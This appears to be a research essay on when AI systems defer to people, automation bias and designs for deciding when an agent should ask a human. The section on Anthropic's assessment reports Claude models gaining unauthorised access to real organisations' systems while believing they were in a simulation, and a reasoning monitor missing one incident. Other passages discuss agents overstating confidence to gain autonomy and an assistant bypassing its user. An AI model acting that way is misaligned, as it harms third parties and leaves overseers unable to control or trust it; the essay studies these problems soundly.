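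When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16% when the advice came from nine other models. The 16% is not much higher than the 10% to 12% of such questions the models got wrong without advice. On moral questions, the figures were 64% for experts and 39% for other models. Advice from friends had about as much effect as advice from other models.

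Bajaj and Tiganj then had one human and one language model disagree. The tested models seldom changed their answers, but when they did, they sided with a human expert 81% to 95% of the time. If the human was only a friend, they sided with the other model more often.

The word "expert" may therefore matter more than whether the adviser is human. The researchers never described an AI adviser as an expert, so their results can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of being human. Most people who use an assistant aren't labeled as experts, but Yao and colleagues found that a user who insisted on an answer generally swayed models more than a professor of the subject did. Users may influence models simply because they are the ones talking to them.

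A model may also act on a different view of people than the one it expresses. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms for 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, the models rated the human expert 5 to 31 points higher on average.

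They then showed the models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. When the human was more accurate, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time. They underrated a person despite evidence of her skill, the same mistake that led the hotel assistant Rob to bypass Alice.

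Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models no longer said they trusted humans more, and they more often gave the algorithm the higher rating. But they were much better than the older models at betting on the stronger predictor. The study's regression implies that the smaller new models chose a stronger human about 93% of the time. Some preference for algorithms may remain, but the effect was just short of statistical significance.

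This is encouraging because it means newer models can usually recognise the better judge from a short record. But they were comparing two other judges, and a model that compares an expert with an algorithm fairly could still overrate itself against the expert.

A person without such a record may have more difficulty persuading a model. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and one disagreed with the rest. That source became much more influential when it added a description of its method and some statistics, even if the statistics were impossible. Models picked it as the most credible 7% to 36% of the time when it gave only its estimate, and 76% to 100% of the time when it added impossible statistics. They could often spot the problem when they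 saw the claim alone. A model might therefore trust a spreadsheet with bad statistics over an owner who knows from long experience that oranges won't sell.

Deference can also depend on what the advice implies. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in computer code using notes from an analysis tool. False assurances that a safeguard was present reduced some models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a safeguard was missing never reduced their accuracy significantly, because the models often checked the code and disputed the warning. If models treated people's advice in the same way, they would examine a veto more critically than an approval. Nobody has shown that they do, and the results on sycophancy suggest the opposite.

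### Confidence and the decision to ask

An AI that keeps a decision never hears the person's objection, so it also matters what makes a model ask. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven models a choice between answering a question and consulting an expert. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer none, whoever gave it, but consulting the expert could involve a fixed fee c and a waiting cost w. If the model's chance of being right is z and the expert's is a, the model should consult the expert when

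$$z<a-c-w$$

If an expert is right 80% of the time, asking is free, and waiting for the reply carries a penalty of 0.1, a model should ask the expert only when it is less than 70% sure of its own answer.

The models asked for help more often when they were less sure, as this rule requires, but they barely responded to the expert's accuracy. When there was no penalty for waiting, they asked for help on between 38% and 98% of the questions they were least sure of, but only between 0% and 52% of those they were surest of. When there was no penalty for asking, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the share of questions they asked about by about 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

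These models therefore did little to compare their own judgment with the expert's. An overconfident model of this kind would ask the expert too rarely, and telling it that the expert was highly competent would barely help. Underrating the expert would also make little difference to how often it asked.

The models also ignored the penalty for waiting. When the penalty was 1.5 points, a model that got a right answer from the expert ended up with −0.5 points, while one that gave a wrong answer itself got zero. Asking was therefore never worthwhile, however unsure the model was, but the seven models still asked between 21% and 94% of the time. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 asked more than half the time at this penalty. Some models asked more often with a small penalty than with none.

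In a separate task without quiz questions, You et al. found that all seven models could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger. But when the models had to work out from the accuracies and the cost whether answering or asking would score higher, they chose correctly only 58.5% to 69% of the time. Always asking would have been correct 50% of the time. When the researchers supplied both expected scores, the models were right at least 83% of the time. Their reasoning modes were switched off, so they may have failed partly because they couldn't work through the calculation before choosing.

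Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the opposite mistake. Their models could answer a question or decline, and they lost λ points for a wrong answer, gained one for a right answer and got zero for declining. A model with confidence p should answer only if

$$p\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

When a wrong answer lost ten points, a model needed to be at least 91% sure for answering to be worthwhile. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, yet the models in the study almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini's choices about whether to answer matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. If it had followed that confidence, its average loss relative to the penalty would have been more than 80% smaller.

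GPT-5-mini was very overconfident on these questions, but overconfidence can't explain its failure to decline them. Even its inflated stated confidence was low enough that it should usually have declined. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Other experiments do show confidence affecting decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of a larger Gemma model to make it more or less confident. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7% when they raised it as far as they could. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% at the lowest confidence and 54% at the highest.

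This is strong evidence that something like confidence controls whether the model keeps a decision. But the researchers chose which activity to change by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering to declining with cases where the preference was slight. So they may have changed the model's readiness to answer as well as its belief that the answer was right.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later commit to an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. High stated confidence may therefore help predict that a model won't defer, even if it is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

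Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also told models to ask an "oracle" model for help whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the models asked more often as the threshold rose. Stating the threshold may explain why these results look better than those of Wang and colleagues, whose models had to work it out from a penalty. Even so, the wording of the instructions mattered a lot. Gemma hardly responded to the original version, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a good one.

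Models also differ greatly in how sure they need to be before they act alone. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, then choose whether to act on each one or pass it to a human. Every model passed fewer decisions to a human when the researchers told it that its prediction was more likely to be right. But a model's estimate of its own accuracy didn't predict how readily it passed decisions to a human.

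| Model | Estimate of its own accuracy | Accuracy at which it passes on half its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | Above 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | Above 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 53% |

The models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Mixtral was very overconfident, but it was so cautious that, by the researchers' estimate, it would have passed on more than half its decisions even if it had been certain to be right. GPT-5-mini was nearly right about its average accuracy, but it usually acted alone unless its predictions were little better than a coin toss. (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the models' estimates of themselves from how often they passed on decisions without information about accuracy, so these figures are not independent of the behaviour they are meant to explain.)

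A single model usually defers less when it is more confident, but differences in caution between models can easily outweigh differences in confidence. A developer who replaced an overconfident model with a better calibrated one might therefore find that the new model consulted people less.

### When a mistaken belief suits the task

Models can also hold on to mistaken beliefs during real work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

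In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, but other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise them as real when they saw the same pieces of evidence separately. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

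This resembles overconfidence, since the models stated a belief more firmly than the evidence justified and acted on it when they should have stopped. But the mistaken belief was about their own situation. They didn't consider a person's objection and conclude that they knew better, so the incidents are not examples of overplacement.

Pursuing the task may also have helped cause the belief. The belief allowed the model to continue, much as confidence helped the people who had to convince others in the persuasion experiments. If so, training the model to forecast better in ordinary tests might not prevent the same mistake when accepting the evidence would keep it from continuing its task.

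Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its main failure was not checking what people had permitted. In replays, it went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

None of the experiments above measured whether a more confident model tries harder to persuade people, but the Anthropic assessment includes a related result. Anthropic tested whether new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning convinced the monitor that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight.

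## Do people give more influence to a confident AI?

An overconfident AI can gain influence without seeking it, since people may follow its advice just because it sounds sure. In experiments, people adopt more of an AI's advice when it states higher confidence, and few notice when that confidence is unjustified. People are harder to mislead when they quickly learn whether the advice was right.

### Automation bias

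Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in research on aviation, where crews depend on automatic warnings. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a fuel leak because no warning light came on.

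The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the bias persists with newer AI tools, and cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) showed each participant ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants had to accept or reject each figure. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven answers, and four of those seven figures were wrong.

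Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them accept more figures, both right and wrong, but didn't lower their overall accuracy, which was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half. Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong figures than those who were sceptical. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong figures.

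How well people checked also depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the task's rules about which emissions to count. All the figures had the AI label, so we can't tell whether people would have checked a colleague's work better.

Experts can also abandon right answers when an AI gives wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. The AI reduced their average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. It helped less with judging whether a sample contained at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain DNA test. The specialists switched to the AI's side of that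 threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, going from right to wrong in 38 and from wrong to right in 29.

Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 harmful switches as automation bias, a rate of about 7%. The rate would be higher if they had counted only cases in which the specialist started out right and the AI was wrong. But some specialists might have changed their minds after two weeks even without the AI, and the study had no group to test this. A ten-second limit didn't make harmful switches more common, but it raised the average error in those cases from 19 points to 28. Specialists with more experience relied on the AI less.

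### When the AI states its confidence

Neither experiment varied how sure the AI sounded, but Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) did in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26% without help.

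The table compares how common each mistake was with how common the right response was. A score of 1 means the two were equally common.

| AI's stated confidence | Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence from the AI led more people to accept wrong advice, and low confidence led many more to reject right advice. When the AI was confident in right answers and unsure of wrong ones, its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points. When it was the other way round, their accuracy rose by only 2 points.

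Participants also rated the advice as slightly more useful when its confidence was justified, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when it wasn't. But people who just followed the label would produce much the same pattern of right and wrong answers. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles.

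Even a mildly overconfident AI affects people. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people guess which city a photo showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups differed only in how confident the AI said it was.

| AI's average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in people's accuracy |
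|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People adopted an AI's advice more often when it overstated its confidence by 10 points, which comes close to directly answering whether they give more influence to a confident AI. They also made worse decisions than with a calibrated AI, and the rate at which they adopted bad advice rose from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of the people who worked with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

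In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the AI's miscalibration and showed them the right answers during practice. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants adopted less bad advice. But they trusted the AI less and rejected more good advice, so they did no better overall. A warning may therefore reduce an overconfident AI's influence without helping people use it well.

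### Confidence that rubs off on people

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. Several of the same researchers tested this in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They had 270 people predict from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI, and 40 more alone. The AI was well calibrated, with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of about 80%. The participants were right about 64% of the time.

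While the participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone. This happened even when they only watched the AI decide. Their accuracy didn't change, and 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the shift made most participants' calibration worse. Before they encountered the AI, the more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident. Afterwards, there was no clear relationship between accuracy and confidence.

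Even a calibrated AI can make people overconfident if it is better at the task than they are. An overconfident AI could presumably do more harm. Sun and colleagues found that input from a language model more than doubled people's overconfidence. But the experiment had no group that worked without the AI or with a less confident one, so something else could have caused part of the change.

Extra self-confidence doesn't always add to the AI's influence. When the AI acted as an adviser, the participants with the worst calibration were less likely to take its advice, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers attribute this to these people having become surer of their own predictions. In the shop owner's case, an assistant's confident manner could make her trust its forecasts more, but also make her surer of her own.

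### When people hold back

People also reject good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team settled on its own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams missed a chance to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. Overall, they did better than either the people or the AIs alone.

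Many of the missed chances came from one of the AIs agreeing with a team's wrong answer. When this happened, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. The strongest teams were especially prone to this. Using an AI's confidence score to choose between its answer and the team's worked about as well as chance.

On other questions, an AI could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The players could mute it for the rest of the game. In one match, an AI was 90% confident that a clue about a man in a multicoloured top hat pointed to Willy Wonka. The answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI at once. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, although 73% of the mutings came later than would have been best. An overconfident AI can therefore lose authority quickly when its mistakes are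 obvious and harmful to the team's score.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that many studies found automation bias while others found little or none, and that studies disagree about whether experts show it in their own field. Expertise probably helps, because experts can check a recommendation against what they already know, while beginners may have only the AI's confidence to judge it by.

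Feedback can partly make up for a lack of expertise. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss some of them with an AI. The AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

| | AI that had always been right | AI that had always been wrong |
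|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| People never learned the right answer | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

Without feedback, an AI that was always wrong was about as persuasive as one that was always right. People tended to trust the AI from the start and stopped only when they found out it was wrong. The shop owner will know within days whether the oranges sold, so she can learn how far to trust the assistant with ordering. She may not know for years whether a second stall was a good idea, and until then a confident assistant could keep her trust even if its advice was bad.

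### Trusted advice and persuasive advice

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But people who prefer an AI's advice don't necessarily act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including those who gave advice.

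People rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 to charity after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the AI didn't push people to give more. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. It also affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

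AIs have much more effect when they are instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, AIs and people tried to persuade participants of positions on British policy, and the researchers measured the change in agreement on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points. The AIs raised it by 4.6 points more, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to prepare and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment on real donations to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

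The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The experiments therefore show that an AI can change minds if it tries, but they don't show that sounding confident helps.

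Together, these results suggest that an AI changes people's minds mainly when it tries to, however much they trust it. An assistant that only chats with the shop owner about her plans may not change them, but one that is convinced she is about to make a mistake has a reason to argue the way Hackenburg and colleagues told their AIs to.

### A veto that checks nothing

If people approve whatever an AI proposes, their veto no longer protects them. Suppose the person in the off-switch game approves a share a of proposals without checking them and judges the rest as carefully as before. If the action looks good on average, the AI's gain from asking instead of acting becomes

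$$\Delta_a=(1-a)\,\Delta_0$$

where Δ₀ is the gain if she checked everything. The proposals she waves through have the same result as if the AI had acted without her, so only the others contribute to the gain. The table applies this to Rob's original hotel booking, worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, who errs 10% of the time when she checks.

| Share of proposals Alice approves without checking | Value of asking | Gain over booking without her |
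|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

If Alice approves everything, Rob gains nothing by proposing a booking instead of making it. Rob may still ask every time, but nobody checks its bookings. It also has no reason to protect her veto, and if asking caused even a small delay, Rob would have a reason to stop.

An overconfident AI that would bypass a careful person may be willing to consult a compliant one. The overprecise Rob, which believed the booking was worth between −5 and 25, expected to lose 0.67 by asking an Alice who checked everything, so it bypassed her. Under the formula, that expected loss falls to zero if she approves everything. Rob would then appear to defer perfectly in a log of its requests, although Alice would be 5.4 worse off per booking than if she had checked them.

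Most people are not that compliant, and a veto can catch some kinds of mistakes and miss others. Suppose Alice approves every good booking and catches bad ones as often as Beck and colleagues' participants caught wrong figures. Asking her then gains 6.6 if the problem is as easy to spot as a wrong digit, but only 2.5 if spotting it takes an understanding of the rules.

An AI's stated confidence can weaken the veto further. A busy person might decide to check only the proposals that the AI is less than 90% sure of, which would work well if the AI were reliably less confident in its bad proposals than in its good ones. But one of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested was almost certain beforehand that it would succeed, and it usually failed. A person who applied this rule to such an agent would check almost none of its proposals.

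What happens if the person does nothing also matters. Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a well-known scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves, as in the off-switch game. At level 6, it acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. An inattentive person therefore has to approve a bad action by mistake to let it through at level 5, but at level 6 it goes through if she just misses the deadline.

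### When should people defer to an AI?

People can still do better by trusting an AI over themselves. Suppose the shop's assistant is right about 90% of orders and the owner about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the assistant is right 79% of the time. The owner would be right 90% of the time if she always followed it, but only 80% if she followed her own view in half of their disagreements.

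Some philosophers use this kind of argument to defend "preemption", the view that an expert's judgment should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues against applying this view to AI. An AI may not know something the user knows, and its strong record may lead her to assume it has already taken her reasons into account. An AI also shows fewer signs of doubt than a human expert, and often can't explain its answer in a way she can check. If she stops forming her own view, she may eventually lose the skill to notice its mistakes.

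Lange proposes that an AI's output should count as one reason among others. A person should still normally defer to an AI that has proved more reliable than she is in the relevant field, but she should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself.
2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
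3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
4. She has reasons of her own that the AI has plausibly not considered.

Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the standard for default deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close. People often defend human oversight on moral grounds such as accountability and autonomy. Lange argues that it also makes decisions more accurate, because people sometimes know things that the AI doesn't.

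The experiments suggest that these conditions are hard to apply. People need feedback to notice that an AI keeps making mistakes. Without it, participants in Jones and colleagues' study were persuaded about as often by an AI that was always wrong. The fourth condition also depends on people knowing how strong their own reasons are, which becomes harder if their self-confidence moves towards the AI's.

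Suppose the assistant recommends a large order of oranges, and the owner has just heard that the council will close the street. She judges from this news alone that the order has a 97% chance of losing money. If the assistant doesn't know about the closure and its recommendations are right 90% of the time, the chance of a loss is still about 78%, so she should refuse. But if the assistant says it is 99% sure and she believes it, she will put the chance at only 25% and approve the order.

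## Which designs limit the influence an overconfident AI takes?

The shop owner approved a bad order because she believed an assistant that claimed to be 99% sure. A designer could try to make the assistant's confidence more accurate, or set a minimum confidence for acting without the owner's approval. Both approaches depend on the assistant's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Other designs make an AI defer however sure it is. This protects people from its overconfidence, but they lose the benefit of its judgment when it is right.

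### Training confidence against outcomes

Developers usually train a model's stated confidence by scoring it against whether a single answer or step is right. This works less well for long tasks, where an agent can take many sensible steps and still fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trains an agent to state at every step how likely the whole attempt is to succeed.

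In the main experiment, the agent makes six attempts at each task. If an attempt succeeds, every step in it gets the label Y = 1, and if it fails, every step gets Y = 0. The confidence c that the agent stated at a step then earns a reward of

$$1-(c-Y)^2$$

which is one minus the Brier score. Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 20%. Stating 99% earns 0.22 on average, while stating 20% earns 0.84, more than any other number would. Training reinforces the steps that did better than the average for the six attempts, counting both this reward and the success of the attempt.

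Both parts of the reward are necessary. An agent rewarded only for accurate confidence could raise its average reward from 0.84 to 1 by failing on purpose and stating 0% confidence. If success also earns 1, an agent that accurately states its chance of success, p, earns an average of p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p², so improving its chances always increases its average reward. In Hathidara's experiment, the agent succeeded about as often after training as before.

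The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. The ranges cover four versions of the reward.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 48% | 8% to 16% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| AUROC in the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

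Much of the fall in calibration error comes from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so stating 6% confidence every time would have removed almost all of the error. The measures in the last two rows are better evidence of whether the agent learned to tell which tasks it would complete, and they improved less.

The agent mostly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In one test before training, it estimated a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first estimates somewhat predicted which tasks it would complete. But it became no better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, it did improve at this during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

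An AI shop assistant with this training might learn that it is bad at ordering for public holidays and leave those orders to the owner, but it probably wouldn't notice when an ordinary weekly order was going wrong.

Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts, where the gains looked larger. AUROC rose from around 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. However, in two of the three, a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained confidence. Six different reward formulas led to similar results, all far better than training without any reward for confidence.

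This training has little effect on task performance, but it requires tasks whose outcomes are clear and arrive soon enough to learn from. Nobody has shown that the resulting caution carries over to decisions like opening a second stall, where the outcome may take years. The training also covers only the agent's estimate of itself, so an agent that underrates the owner would still do so.

In these experiments, the agent's stated confidence had no effect on what it could do. If people let the agent act alone when it stated high confidence, and acting alone earned it more reward, it would have a reason to overstate its confidence. Human subjects in Benoit and colleagues' experiment overstated theirs to gain control.

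### Asking a separate reviewer

One response is to get the estimate from a reviewer that gains nothing if permission is granted, such as a bug-hunting agent. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, bug-hunting agents were less overconfident than ordinary reviewers.

A review requires extra computation and delays the work, and even those agents were poor at separating good work from bad. A reviewer built on the same model as the first agent probably misses many of the same errors. This objection is weaker if the reviewer has information the agent lacked, such as new test results, but then the improvement may come from the tests rather than the second opinion.

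### Pricing a mistake before acting

A developer can also make an agent compare the expected results of acting and asking. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point if a task succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. It can pass the task to an engineer, whose time costs 0.1 points and who succeeds 95% of the time. Asking her is worth

$$0.95\times1-0.05\times4-0.1=0.65$$

If the agent's own chance of success is p, acting alone is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This is more than 0.65 only if p is above 93%. In general, with a gain g from success, a loss l from failure, a cost c of asking and a success rate h for the person, the agent should act alone only if

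$$p>h-\frac{c}{g+l}$$

This is the rule from *When Thinking Pays Off* with the person and the AI swapped. It works well for an agent that knows its own chances of success. But one of Kaddour and colleagues' agents predicted a 99% success rate and achieved 22%. That agent would pass the test and expect to earn 0.95 per task, but it would earn 5 × 0.22 − 4 = −2.9, compared with 0.65 if it had asked.

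Raising the penalty for failure would not stop this agent, because the penalty applies to the engineer's failures too. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the confidence needed to act alone would rise only from 93% to just under 95%, the engineer's own success rate, and an agent that was 99% sure would still act alone. An agent can also meet the threshold by underrating the engineer. If it thought she succeeded only 70% of the time, it would need just 68% confidence.

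A better remedy is to replace the agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate. If it has succeeded in 22% of the tasks where it stated 99%, the developer can use 22% in the rule, and the agent will ask. This loses little, because even if the agent could identify exactly which 22% of tasks it would complete, and did only those itself, it would earn an average of 0.73 per task, compared with 0.65 for always asking. Better self-knowledge could therefore gain this agent at most 0.08 per task over always asking, whereas trusting its stated confidence loses 3.55.

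An agent's track record is less helpful for a new kind of task, because the agent may do much worse on it than on earlier ones. The developer could make the agent ask people about anything unfamiliar, but someone would have to decide what counts as unfamiliar, and people would have to answer more questions.

The rule also produces needless questions when an agent is underconfident. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time but states 90% confidence will ask, and earn 0.65 instead of the 0.85 it would average by acting without asking. Better calibration won't reduce the questions if the agent fails too often. Even the steps Hathidara's agents were most confident about belonged to successful attempts at most 66% of the time. With the payoffs above, those agents should ask about nearly everything.

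Another objection is that language models often fail to apply such rules. In experiments by You and colleagues, models did much better when researchers supplied the expected scores than when the models had to calculate them. A developer can therefore leave the comparison to ordinary software outside the model. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes an early system of this kind, Electric Elves, which scheduled meetings and ordered meals for researchers at the University of Southern California for six months. To decide when to hand over a decision, it weighed the likely quality of each party's choice, the chance of getting a reply in time and the harm from waiting.

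### Learning when to ask

In the pricing rule, the developer specifies when the agent should ask. In *The Oversight Game*, the agent learns this from experience, and the person learns when to check. At each step, an existing AI proposes an action. A control layer around the AI decides whether to act or ask, while the person simultaneously decides whether to trust or check.

| | Person trusts | Person checks |
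|---|---|---|
| AI acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the AI down |

The choices are simultaneous because a busy person can't look at every action before deciding where to direct her attention. Checking has an effect only if the AI asks.

The main theorem concerns an AI that switches from asking to acting in one situation. Under certain assumptions, if the switch makes the AI better off, it can't make the person worse off. The first assumption is that the two are playing a "Markov potential game". This means that their long-run values can be written with a shared part Φ:

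$$V_{\mathrm{AI}}=\Phi(\pi_{\mathrm{AI}},\pi_{\mathrm{H}})+U_{\mathrm{AI}}(\pi_{\mathrm{H}})$$

$$V_{\mathrm{H}}=\Phi(\pi_{\mathrm{AI}},\pi_{\mathrm{H}})+U_{\mathrm{H}}(\pi_{\mathrm{AI}})$$

Here π is each side's way of choosing. The private part of the AI's payoff depends only on what the person does, so when the AI alone changes how it chooses, it can gain only if Φ rises. The person gains the same rise in Φ, but her private part could still fall. The theorem needs a second assumption, the "ask-burden" condition, to rule this out. Roughly, she must not value being asked for its own sake. An owner who likes being in charge of her shop may not meet it.

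The theorem is also about actual gains, not the gains an AI expects. An overconfident AI may expect acting alone to help when it will leave both sides worse off. The theorem doesn't rule out that mistake, so its protection depends on how well the AI has learned the consequences of acting.

The guarantee weakens if the two sides' interests differ slightly. If each side's reward at every step can depart from a common reward by up to κ, a switch that benefits the AI can leave the person worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99, that is 400κ, so a small conflict at each step could in principle lead to a large loss.

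### Two ways to settle down

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the person the same reward. In one experiment, *The Oversight Game* uses a shared reward that subtracts 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and checking. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe and a check always prevents it, the shared result is as follows:

| | Person trusts | Person checks |
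|---|---|---|
| AI acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best result comes when the AI asks and the person checks. *The Oversight Game* proves that if any safe arrangement exists, there is also a safe one with the least possible oversight, and neither side can improve on it by a change that keeps it safe. But the top left cell, where the AI never asks and the person never checks, is also stable, because either one would lose 0.1 points by changing alone. A person who stops checking because of automation bias could therefore teach the AI to stop asking.

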